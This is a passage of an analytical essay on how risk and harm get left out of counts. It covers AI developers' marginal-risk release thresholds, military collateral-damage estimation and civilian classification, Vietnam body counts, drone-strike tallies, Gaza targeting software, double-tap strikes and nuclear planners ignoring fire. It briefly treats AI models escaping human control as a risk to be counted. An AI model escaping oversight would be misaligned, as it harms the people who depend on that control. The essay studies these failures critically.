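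The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, it harms the people who use it, and a rival's bad chatbot hasn't already harmed them. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. The damage in these cases isn't redundant, so counting either agent's contribution as zero would be a mistake.

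A company also has to know what its rival has built. Williams and colleagues note that developers struggle to measure even their own models' abilities, and that outsiders can't see all of a developer's safeguards. A company under pressure to release may find it easy to believe that its rival is careless.

### Five small steps

Suppose a company may release a model only if it adds no more than 3 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and five releases each add 2 points. Even with perfect measurement, the rule would allow every release, although together they add 10 points.

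| Release | Total added so far | Added to the models already available | Added to the world before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 (passes) | 2 (passes) |
| 2 | 4 | 2 (passes) | 4 (fails) |
| 3 | 6 | 2 (passes) | 6 (fails) |
| 4 | 8 | 2 (passes) | 8 (fails) |
| 5 | 10 | 2 (passes) | 10 (fails) |

All five releases pass the test in the third column, but together they add 10 points, more than three times the limit. A single release that added 10 points would fail. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, as each loss does under the stepwise baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the moving baseline "post-AI" and the fixed one "pre-AI", and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they mean.

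The AI researcher David Scott Krueger, in *Marginal Risk is BS*, observes that a company can satisfy any limit on added risk per release by splitting the same progress into smaller releases. A limit on how fast risk may rise would close that loophole for one company but wouldn't be enough for an industry, because ten companies that each add one point of risk a month add about ten points together. Parfit made much the same argument in 1984 about nuclear engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance. With enough reactors and enough parts in each, they would soon have run that risk a million times.

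A fixed baseline can also make a harmless copy look as dangerous as the original. If the second model merely copied the first and added nothing, the comparison with the old world would still show 2 points.

A reader's comment on Krueger's post shows how much redundancy can shrink the marginal figure. In the example, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds only 2.9 points and would stay within a 3-point limit. If each developer's project carried a 1% risk instead, the third would add almost the full point. The marginal test is most lenient where the danger is greatest, because the other developers have already left little room for the risk to rise.

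Krueger had argued that with three to ten developers, one developer's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. He accepted the correction, but added that his estimate is more accurate when the risks are small.

Some courts have dealt with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator can say that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine. In some countries, the court would still hold every operator liable, because the law there drops the but-for test when several parties contribute to a harm.

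### When the others respond

A company's choice can also change what its rivals do, in which case it shouldn't treat their damage as given. Suppose a company adds 1 point of risk by lowering its safeguards, and four others cite this as their reason to do the same. Its decision has added 5 points. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends counterfactual reasoning by arguing that it should include such responses. In its example, a group can save a hundred lives by working together or two hundred by working separately. If one person's leaving would lead the others to leave too, she saves an extra hundred lives by leaving.

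The same reasoning applies to a company that becomes more careful. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. If rivals' releases are taken as given, a pause by one company may remove little risk, but it can remove much more if it influences competitors or lawmakers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's voluntary steps, proposes legislation, and rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

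## How do military casualty rules leave people out of the count?

Before an air strike, military planners estimate how many civilians it will kill and check that figure against a threshold, much as the AI companies in the previous section compare the risk a new model adds with a limit. The estimate may omit some of the people in the strike area. Planners could leave someone out because she was going to die anyway, which would be a harm baseline in the strict sense. But in the cases that reporters and officials have documented, people were missing from the estimate because someone had classified them as fighters or assumed they had left the area.

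### From a legal test to a number

Article 51(5)(b) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this test proportionality. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck list the same rule as customary law that applies in both civil wars and wars between states. A report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds that incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker has also taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it.

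The test concerns expected harm, so a commander who had good reason to expect no civilian deaths hasn't broken the rule if some occur. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumptions behind the estimate. The test counts only harm to civilians, so it leaves out the deaths of fighters, which are often the advantage the attacker wants. Read literally, the rule even leaves out wounded fighters who can no longer defend themselves, although nobody may attack them directly.

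US planners quantify the expected harm through a procedure called collateral damage estimation. They check what is near the target, estimate how far the weapon's effects will reach, and look for a smaller bomb or a different time that would endanger fewer people. If people would still be at risk, they estimate how many are likely to be in each affected building, given its type and the time of day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) is an early edition of the policy. The current edition is classified, according to Defense Daily.

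The estimate of civilian deaths can determine who has to approve a strike. Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than thirty civilians. They asked for it more than fifty times and got it every time. US forces fighting Islamic State in Iraq and Syria also used numerical limits, known as non-combatant casualty cut-off values, which the Pentagon removed from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reports.

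This kind of threshold is separate from the proportionality test. Killing three civilians can be excessive if the target is one lookout with a radio, and killing forty may be lawful if the target is a missile about to hit a city. But the threshold determines how senior an officer reviews the strike, so an estimate that leaves people out can make the strike seem routine.

### Three different zeros

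We can add one term to the formula for harm:

harm to person i = wᵢ × max(0, bᵢ − uᵢ)

Here wᵢ is 1 if the person's death would count as civilian harm and 0 if it wouldn't. As before, bᵢ is 1 if she would be alive without the strike, and uᵢ is 1 if she is alive after it. Planners can bring the count to zero by changing any of the three.

| What planners presume | w | b | u | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
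| She is a civilian and at home | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She is a fighter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| She left after a warning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| She will die anyway | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row changes the baseline. The two rows above it classify people by who they are and where they are at the moment of the strike. Someone could in principle check those facts by looking, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the strike.

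The distinction matters for fixing the count, because even a perfect forecast of what would have happened without the bomb would not add a shopkeeper whom planners have wrongly listed as a fighter. His w would still be 0. But each of the three presumptions has the same effect if it is wrong, which is that a civilian's death goes uncounted.

The law doesn't support the second presumption as a general rule either. The protocol requires attackers to give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. But a civilian who stays after a warning, perhaps because her mother can't walk, is still a civilian.

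### Twelve people on a list

Suppose planners are considering a strike on a house and have a list of twelve people who live there. A strike expected to kill more than five civilians needs a general's approval. The planners presume that five of the twelve are fighters because they are men of fighting age, and that another four have left because their part of the house received a warning. That leaves three people in the count, so the local commander can approve the strike.

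Now suppose each of the five men has a 60% chance of being a civilian, each of the four supposed evacuees has a 25% chance of having stayed, and the bomb kills everyone inside. The expected number of civilian deaths is

5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.25 + 3 = 7

| Counting rule | Five men | Four supposed evacuees | Three others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both presumptions | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the men presumed fighters | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
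| Only the four presumed gone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Neither presumption, real odds | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Everyone counts as a civilian at home | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The presumption about the men matters most in this example. If the planners corrected only the evacuation figure, counting the evacuees at their real odds, the total would still be under the limit. With that correction, the strike would stay within the limit only if each man were at least 80% likely to be a fighter.

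The average of seven also doesn't show how unlikely the planners' figure is. If each civilian's chance of dying is independent of the others', more than five die in about 86% of strikes, and exactly three die in about one in three hundred.

Each man here is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, so presuming that he is a fighter puts him in the less likely category. Rounding everyone to the likelier category would give a count of eight civilians. The flood forecast also rounded, treating a 30% chance of survival as zero, but it at least chose the likelier outcome for each crate.

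If the decision were sent to a general, the general might still approve seven deaths, but would at least do so knowingly.

The same presumptions can shape the report written after the strike. If an officer records all five dead men as fighters and counts a man who ignored the warning as a sixth, the tally of civilian deaths can come close to the estimate, and the method appears to work. Across a hundred such strikes, the estimates would add up to 300 civilian deaths when the expected number was 700.

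### Body counts and free-fire zones in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. DocsTeach's *MACV Directive 88* reproduces the US command's directive listing 110 measures of progress, some of which led units to count enemy dead. Nick Turse, in an extract published by Guernica, calls the body count the military's scorecard. Commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point", when they would be killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them.

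When a unit recorded a dead farmer as an enemy fighter, the effect was worse than counting his death as zero harm, because the death also added to the measured success. In the terms used for AI agents, his death moved from the penalty to the reward.

Turse also went through Army records of war crimes investigations, which contain 320 incidents that investigators substantiated and more than 500 allegations that they couldn't prove or discounted. Turse quotes an anonymous 1970 letter in which a sergeant blamed unreported killings of civilians by the 9th Infantry Division in the Mekong Delta on pressure for high body counts. The sergeant estimated that there were 1,200 to 1,500 such killings a month. The letter's daily figures are inconsistent, because four battalions each killing fifteen to twenty people a day would kill sixty to eighty in total, not forty to fifty as the sergeant wrote.

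The division's own figures also suggest this. During Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, it reported about 10,900 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, or about one weapon for every fifteen bodies. The division explained that it had made many of the kills at night or from the air, and that many guerrillas carried no weapon. That could account for some of the gap. But an internal Army review, which Turse later found in the archives, judged that between 5,000 and 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians.

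General William Westmoreland, who led US forces in Vietnam, later tried to distance himself and the Army from the term "body count". Julian Ewell, who commanded the 9th Division, defended the approach in a 1974 Army study with Ira Hunt, arguing that emphasising maximum damage to the enemy had ended up "unbrutalizing" the war for the South Vietnamese people. The historian Edwin Moïse finds that the Army's weekly figures for Americans killed in combat were quite accurate. Unlike the count of enemy dead, those figures didn't require anyone to decide which side the dead were on.

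Officials told villagers to leave free-fire zones and then presumed that no friendly people remained, so units could fire into the zones without further clearance. Officially, this was a rule about coordination and did not permit killing civilians. At the end of 1965 the US command replaced the term with "specified strike zone". Many villagers stayed in the zones or came back. Jonathan Schell, who flew with American spotter pilots over Quang Ngai province in 1967 and wrote about it for The New Yorker, described people living in areas the military had declared open to attack. Soldiers who believed all the civilians had gone could easily take whoever was left for the enemy.

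### Military-age men

In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in The New York Times on how the Obama administration counted deaths from drone strikes. Several officials told them that the method in effect treated every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant, unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. One senior official put the number of civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama in single digits. Three former intelligence officials found it hard to believe the number was so low.

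In the same article, counterterrorism officials defended the method as simple logic, arguing that a man found with a senior Al-Qaeda operative is probably up to no good. That may be true of a man in the operative's car, but the argument is much weaker for one walking past it. Evidence that clears a dead man also turns up only if somebody looks for it, which is hard in a remote area where the US has no troops.

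The government later denied that it had such a blanket rule. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence published figures for 473 strikes outside war zones such as Afghanistan and Iraq, and explained that men of military age may be non-combatants and that the government doesn't treat everyone near a target as a combatant. The Pentagon gave a similar answer when the reporter Charlie Savage asked, in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, about people who support an armed group without belonging to it or fighting. It said it would count them as non-combatants both before and after a strike.

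These statements don't quite contradict the 2012 report. A method can presume that most men are fighters without presuming it of all of them, and Becker and Shane relied on officials' descriptions, not on a written rule. The 2016 figures show how much the civilian toll depends on who is classified as a combatant. The government counted 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths and roughly 2,400 to 2,600 combatant deaths. If one in ten of those combatants was a civilian, the civilian toll would rise by about 240, to three to five times the official figure.

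The status of women and children can also be in doubt. In March 2019 a US strike killed about 80 people at Baghuz, the last Syrian town that Islamic State held. When The New York Times asked about it in 2021, US Central Command said the dead included 16 fighters and four civilians. It could not say that the other 60 were civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. A Pentagon review in 2022 raised the count of fighters killed to 52 and kept the count of civilians killed at four.

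The Pentagon's count for 2025 also depends on whom it classifies as a civilian. In the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the command for Latin America lists no incident that year in which its operations probably harmed a civilian. Yet US forces have been striking boats that the administration accuses of carrying drugs, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites a tally of more than 200 people killed since September 2025, some of them in 2026. The administration calls the targets narco-terrorists. The department says it excludes people who have lost their civilian protection by engaging in hostilities, and it refers readers to its law of war manual for the difference between civilians and combatants. If the people on the boats were civilians suspected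 of smuggling, the true figure for the region is well above zero.

### Warnings and target lists in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza shows how the first two presumptions can combine. On 13 October 2023, six days after Hamas's attack, the Israeli army told more than a million people in the north to move south within 24 hours. About a week later, Reuters reported on leaflets warning that anyone who stayed might be regarded as an accomplice of a terrorist organisation. The army replied that it did not intend to treat people who stayed as members of the group, and that it doesn't target civilians.

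The reply matters because the policy in the leaflets would have left the same person out of the count twice. Planners who assume that she has left don't include her in the estimate, and if soldiers then find her there, they treat her presence as evidence that she is an enemy.

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers often spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the system had been wrong about 10% of the time in a check. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted fifteen or twenty civilian deaths for each junior militant, and sometimes more than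 a hundred for a senior commander.

The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, said that analysts examine each target independently, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The system remains secret, so neither side's account can be checked against it. But in December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers endanger up to twenty civilians per strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law.

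Abraham's sources also said the army used software to estimate how many people were in a house. The software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had left. If half had left, a house that normally held ten people was counted as holding five. The sources said that, to save time, nobody watched the house to see who was there. The New York Times also found that the army often relied on a statistical model based on phone use across a neighbourhood.

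Counting five people is much better than presuming that the house is empty, and it resembles the repair that protected the crates by listing each one in the accounts at 0.3. But families tend to leave together. Suppose ten houses held ten people each, and half the families have left. The software estimates five people in every house. That average is correct, but each house actually holds either ten people or none, and a limit of seven would allow strikes on all ten houses, including the five that are still full.

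The average is also wrong once the army chooses which houses to hit. According to Abraham, another system alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home. If he is at home, his family probably hasn't left. Strikes on the five full houses would then kill 50 people, including the targets, although the software had counted only 25.

### People who would have died anyway

The third presumption appears to be undocumented. In the Vietnam, drone and Gaza cases, no officials or reporters described planners leaving civilians out of an estimate because something else was about to kill them. The drone that bombs doomed refugees comes from a thought experiment. The closest real argument concerned passengers on a hijacked plane, and defenders of Germany's 2005 law used it to justify a power to shoot the plane down, not a way of counting the dead.

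The US rules for counting casualties after a strike, by contrast, are based on causation. As the Department of War describes them, assessors ask whether US operations directly killed or injured civilians. A civilian killed by a bomb an hour before he would have died of existing wounds still belongs in the count, because assessors do not compare his death with what would have happened otherwise.

Estimates made before a strike are harder to assess because the current method is classified. A planner could have reasoned this way without it appearing in the public record. An investigator would also struggle to detect this reasoning afterwards, because a woman's body in the ruins would show that she hadn't left, but not whether she would have survived without the strike.

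### The presumption of civilian status

Additional Protocol I rules out the first presumption by requiring attackers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. For years the US rejected this as a general rule. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", as Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts. Part of the US argument was that presuming civilian status gives fighters more reason to dress and live like civilians, which puts real civilians in greater danger.

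The July 2023 revision reversed this position. Commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from direct attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act quickly on a good-faith assessment of what they knew. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, called the changes significant but thought they created confusion about how to apply them.

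The wording gives no figure for how strong the information has to be. One officer could reasonably decide that a 40% chance of being a fighter isn't enough to treat the five men in the house as fighters. All five would then count as civilians, and the estimate would rise from three to eight. Another officer might decide that a phone record is enough to treat the same men as fighters.

The presumption also doesn't bring the four supposed evacuees into the count, because planners can accept that a woman is a civilian and still record her as absent. Counting them would require a separate rule, such as presuming that people are at home until someone has seen them leave.

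The revision was still in place in August 2026, when the Department of War's annual report on civilian casualties referred readers to the July 2023 edition of the manual.

### What became of the civilian harm programme

A presumption in a manual has little effect unless someone has time to question a target. In 2022 the Pentagon tried to address this with a civilian harm mitigation and response plan, which contained 133 actions under eleven objectives. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in the regional commands. Some worked as "red teams", which challenge what planners believe about a target before a strike.

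The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that seven of the eleven objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 and the other four were partly complete. That month, senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the programme. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the work largely stopped. The Army ended funding for a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025, and none of the objectives was complete by the plan's deadline. The law still requires the Pentagon to have a civilian casualty policy and to run the centre.

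The Under Secretary for Policy replied that reviews were under way but didn't agree that the department needed a plan to ensure it complied with the law. The Joint Staff wanted the inspector general to say that the department was continuing to meet its legal duties.

Most commanders had wanted to keep the programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth polled them in early 2025 on three options: a 65% cut in staff, a small office in Washington or abolition. Nine chose the 65% cut, and two refused all three. Central Command warned that cuts would make it more likely to misidentify targets. It had sixteen specialists and said it needed at least nine, but by the start of the war with Iran in 2026 it had one. Across the Pentagon, staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. The Intercept (2026)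 reports that the centre itself went from forty people to nine during 2025 and is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

On the first day of that war, a US strike hit a school in the city of Minab. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including 120 children. Early accounts of the Pentagon's investigation blamed outdated intelligence. If planners thought the building was military, their estimate would have left out every child in it, even if no one had presumed anything about the children. Hegseth told Congress that the US doesn't target civilians. Senators have asked whether the staff cuts contributed to the strike, but no published evidence settles that.

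The programme may partly return. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring it with seventy full-time staff, and several officials told ProPublica, in an article carried by Defense One, that the commanders had endorsed the idea. The Pentagon didn't respond to ProPublica's questions. JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank, lists provisions on civilian harm investigations in its summary of the 2027 defence bills. But the US sent no delegation when Western governments met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians, though it had helped to found the group (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

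### Counts from outside

Independent groups can also check the military's count, because they don't have to accept its classifications. Airwars, a British organisation, collects local news, social media posts and witness accounts of each strike, grades how reliable they are, and publishes a range of civilian deaths. It estimated that the US-led coalition had probably killed more than 8,000 civilians in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, while the coalition acknowledged about 1,400.

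The gap is smaller for Yemen in 2025. The Department of War counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes in April. (These totals match the department's table, which lists 68 dead and 47 injured in the third strike, at Saada, but its text reverses those two figures.) According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), researchers at Brown University's Costs of War Project counted 208 killed and 341 wounded in Yemen during Trump's second term.

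Unfinished assessments may explain part of the difference. The department was still assessing fifteen more incidents in Yemen, and Human Rights Watch (2026) puts the total at eighteen, including three in Somalia. The standard of proof can also lower the official count, which includes an incident only if it is more likely than not that US forces harmed at least one civilian. That standard is fair for a single case and much easier to meet than proof beyond doubt, but it counts every weakly supported case as zero, and the missing harm can add up over many cases. If twenty reports each had a 40% chance of being one real death, the expected toll would be eight, but the official count would be zero.

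The department says such gaps arise because outside groups use different methods, some rely heavily on media reports, and none has its intelligence or records of operations. This is a weakness in the outside counts, since a family may have good reason not to say that a dead son was a fighter. But because the area was contested, the department did not visit any of the three Yemen sites or interview witnesses there, so it lacked evidence that local reporting can supply.

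Outside evidence has sometimes changed the official figure. The US military had acknowledged that its April 2018 air strike near El Burr, Somalia, killed a woman and a child. In its report for 2025, it added a third civilian, a teenage male, after civil society groups sent in new information and assessors reviewed the footage again and interviewed more people.

Corrections like that need staff and records. The Intercept (2026) reports that in May 2026 the commander of the war in Iran said the US had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The inspector general's findings on the cancelled database became public the same day.

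## How is further damage to a target already hit counted?

Armed forces also assess each strike to decide whether to strike again, a purpose that has little to do with civilians. This battle damage assessment mainly checks whether the target still works. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, defines a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary", so a target that no longer performs its function does not need to be struck again.

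### Does the target still work?

Assessors estimate the physical damage to the target, the functional damage, and the effect on the larger system it belongs to. Physical damage is how much of the target is broken, and functional damage is how much of its ability to function it has lost. Suppose a bomb destroys one span of a ten-span bridge. Most of the bridge is still standing, but no truck can cross it, so the functional damage is total. If the enemy has two more bridges nearby, supplies keep moving and the effect on the system is small. The assessors compare these estimates with what the commander wanted and recommend whether to strike again. Here they might recommend hitting the other two bridges and leaving the first alone until someone repairs it.

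None of the three estimates counts civilians. The deaths of a family sheltering under the bridge, for example, don't affect whether trucks can cross it. US forces assess civilian casualties separately, so they can know a bridge's exact condition without knowing who died there.

Damage to a target's function is what the attacker wants, so it counts as a reward. If f is the share of its function that a target still has, a second strike gains at most f. When f = 0, there is nothing left to gain, which removes a reason to strike. A lost label has the opposite effect, because it reduces the penalty to zero and so removes a reason to hold back.

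When an accurate assessment shows that a target no longer functions, there is no military gain in striking it again, and this protects anyone sheltering in the wreckage. The protection is weaker when the assessors are unsure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a command post under a ruined building still works. A second strike could then bring some gain, so the decision depends on the harm it would do. If the planners assume that striking the ruin again would do no further harm, even a small expected gain is enough to justify the strike.

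### Sixty ruins

Suppose a first wave of bombing destroys 60 buildings in a town, and a second wave hits 50 of the ruins. If 100 people are sheltering in those 50 ruins and the second wave kills 30 of them, the count of destroyed buildings stays at 60.

This happens with any scale that has a top category. Let d be a building's recorded damage, D the highest value on the scale, and h the damage the next strike would do to an intact building. Then

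recorded new damage = min(D, d + h) − d

For a building already at maximum damage, d = D, so the result is 0 however large h is. The arithmetic is the same as for a lost label, except that it sets a maximum on damage instead of a minimum on value.

The cause is different, though, because the label "lost" is a forecast that may turn out wrong, while "destroyed" describes something that has already happened and may be accurate. Better forecasting therefore doesn't help, and neither does changing the comparison date, which made a large difference to the stepwise baseline. The second wave adds no destroyed buildings since the last survey, and the total since before the war is 60 with or without it. The count leaves out harm to people, whom the scale never covered, and the loss of whatever use the ruins still had, such as a dry cellar or a wall that keeps out the wind.

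Counting further damage to the same target as zero is right for some purposes. An official who wants to know how many buildings to replace should count each one once, however many bombs hit it. But it is a mistake to use that figure to measure how much harm the latest attacks did.

### Damage classes in Gaza

The UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, has surveyed buildings in Gaza since the war began in October 2023 by comparing satellite images from different dates. Analysts class each damaged building as destroyed, severely damaged or moderately damaged (UNOSAT, 2025). Software adds a "possibly damaged" class for buildings within 75 metres of a crater or 15 metres of a damaged building. UNOSAT then estimates the number of damaged homes by counting at most a fixed share of the homes in each building. The table shows the July figures beside those that UNOSAT (2025) published for 11 October, the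 day after a ceasefire took effect.

| Class | Share of homes counted as damaged | 8 July 2025 | 11 October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 100% | 102,067 | 123,464 | +21,397 |
| Severely damaged | 100% | 17,421 | 17,116 | −305 |
| Moderately damaged | 50% | 41,895 | 33,857 | −8,038 |
| Possibly damaged | 20% | 31,429 | 23,836 | −7,593 |
| All affected buildings | | 192,812 | 198,273 | +5,461 |

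The total rose by less than 3%, while the number of destroyed buildings rose by 21%. (UNOSAT's summary gives the increases as 4% and 18%, which doesn't quite match its totals.) If no building dropped off the list, at least 15,900 of the newly destroyed buildings were already in July's total as damaged buildings, so the rise in the total leaves out most of that summer's destruction.

The separate damage classes do record further damage when it moves a building into a higher class, which is a good argument for having several. But a building in the top class can't move any higher, so the figures don't show whether any of the 102,067 buildings already destroyed in July were hit again.

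The estimate of damaged homes reaches its maximum sooner, at severe damage. A block of ten flats counts as up to two damaged homes if possibly damaged, five if moderately damaged, and ten if severely damaged. If the block is then flattened, it still counts as ten. If a family had moved back into the one usable room of their flat, the loss of that room would not change the estimate.

UNOSAT calls the October analysis preliminary and says nobody has yet validated it in the field. Its figures for the number of homes in each building date from 2017. The classes describe a building's condition, so they don't show whether bombs or bulldozers destroyed it, or how many attacks it took.

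The weight of rubble reflects some of the further damage that building counts miss, because a severely damaged block that collapses adds debris but no newly damaged homes. UN-Habitat's *Gaza Urban Profile* (2026), which still relies on the October 2025 building counts, puts the total at more than 57.4 million tonnes. This measure also has a ceiling, since a building can't leave more rubble than it weighs, and it doesn't show who was inside.

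### Striking the same place twice

After a first strike, some of the people at the site are dead or trapped, and rescuers, neighbours and journalists arrive. An estimate of civilian deaths made before that strike is therefore a poor guide to how many civilians a second strike would kill.

Suppose planners expect a night strike on an office to endanger two guards. The strike buries both, and ten rescuers come to dig them out. A planner who reuses the old estimate and crosses off the guards gets zero for a second strike. If each guard has a 50% chance of being rescued alive, and the second strike kills everyone there, the deaths it adds are

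10 + 2 × 0.5 = 11

Only one of these eleven expected deaths is missing because of the assumption that the buried guards are as good as dead. The other ten are missing because nobody checked who had arrived, which is more like presuming that residents have left after a warning.

Strikes of this kind are well documented. The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer rescue organisation, define a "double tap" as an attack followed, after a short wait, by a second attack aimed specifically at first responders. Their *People need me* (2025) reports that more than 200 volunteers have been killed doing conflict-related rescue work over about a decade, though not all of them in double taps. Airwars' *Double Tap Strike* archive lists 59 incidents, including the US strike of 2 September 2025 on a boat in the Caribbean.

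The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, found evidence of 11 attacks on rescuers in Pakistan's tribal areas between 2009 and 2011. *Bureau investigation finds fresh evidence CIA drone strikes rescuers* (2013), a later Bureau article reproduced by Common Dreams, reported that al-Libi, an Al-Qaeda leader, died in a series of strikes on one location that killed up to 16 people. If so, congressional aides who reviewed video of his death had not seen all of it. The CIA called any such accusation baseless and said it gave its oversight committees accurate information. Its response addresses the charge about Congress, but not whether the later strikes hit rescuers.

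For Gaza, Airwars' *Israeli strike on Gaza hospital 'premeditated', UN told* counts at least 24 incidents that resemble double taps on rescue efforts. The best known is the strike on Nasser Hospital on 25 August 2025, which killed 22 people, including journalists and rescue workers. *New details but no answers a year after an Israeli strike* (Mednick, 2026) reports that most of them died in the second strike. Israeli officials said the target was a suspected Hamas camera on the roof and that six of the dead had links to Hamas. A soldier privy to discussions of the military's response told the Associated Press that the military could find no evidence linking the camera to Hamas. The camera belonged to a Reuters cameraman, who was among the dead.

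A year later the military said it was still examining the incident and would pass its findings to its legal branch, which decides whether to open a criminal investigation. It has published no findings, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone estimated the casualties again before the second strike. A new estimate would have had to include the people who had come to help.

In another case, an attacker apparently did know that rescuers were there. +972 Magazine's *‘Double tap’ airstrikes* quotes an anonymous source who took part in the November 2023 strike that killed the Hamas commander Ahmed Ghandour in an underground compound. The source said that after the first bombs, the military hit people who had come out of a nearby house to rescue the wounded, though it had "no proof" that they belonged to Hamas. Bombing tunnels releases toxic gases that take time to spread, and the source said the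 army therefore saw strategic value in preventing rescue. The Israeli army has said in reply to other reports that it doesn't target civilians.

If this account is right, the second strike was meant to hit the rescuers, so no ceiling or label hid their deaths. The "lost" label matters for the people still underground. They were likely to die only as long as nobody reached them, and the second strike helped prevent their rescue. Counting them as already lost when judging that strike leaves out the harm it did to them.

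### Counting blast and leaving out fire

American nuclear planners undercounted damage by much more, for a different reason. In her 2004 history *Whole World on Fire*, the Stanford researcher Lynn Eden found that they calculated the damage from a bomb's blast but left out the damage from the fires it would start.

Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified documents, describes Eden's example of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a radius of about 3.5 to 4.5 miles. (Burr's text gives the outer distance as 6.4 miles, but a circle of that radius would cover 129 square miles.) Blast damage would cover a considerably smaller area. Eden's "very conservative estimate" is that fire doubles the damage. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the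 radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage, which would make the area four to 25 times as large.

The planners' stated reason was that nobody could predict fire. A 1961 staff study held that firestorms "may or may not occur". But in 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small concluded that forecasts of fire damage could be as reliable as those of blast damage. Brode then developed a method that planners could have used. In the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, deputy head of the planning staff, cancelled the research. "Fire is gravy," he explained, because it only adds to the damage and nobody particularly needs to measure it.

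Eden argues that an organisation's routines determine which problems it learns to solve. The planners had measured blast since the Second World War, and each new study improved their figures. For one nuclear test in 1953, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant to measure the blast better.

Colley's attitude makes some sense for a planner who wants to be sure of destroying a target, since it is cautious to ignore an uncertain effect, but it is reckless for anyone counting civilian deaths. Ignoring fire can also lead planners to use more weapons. Suppose each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying a target by blast alone, or 75% with fire included, and the weapons succeed or fail independently. To have at least a 90% chance of destroying the target, planners need four weapons if they count only blast and two if they also count fire.

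Senior officials made this objection in 1960. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates thought that considering only blast might inflate the number of weapons required. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote that there would certainly be many firestorms and noted that damage as severe as Hiroshima's would not have met the plan's standard for destruction. The White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told President Eisenhower that the planners had neglected fire and fallout, and Eisenhower later said the briefing had "frightened the devil out of me". The administration was about to leave office, and the planners kept their method.

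The physicist Peter Zimmerman disputed Eden's account in a 2005 review of the book (Zimmerman, in *Whole World on Fire*). He thought Eden saw a conspiracy in what was ordinary bureaucratic inertia, and he pointed out that no reliable way to calculate mass fires existed until the 1980s. Eden's own explanation is close to inertia, at least as Burr summarises it. The lack of a reliable method is a fair excuse for the early planners, but not for cancelling the research after Brode had produced one.

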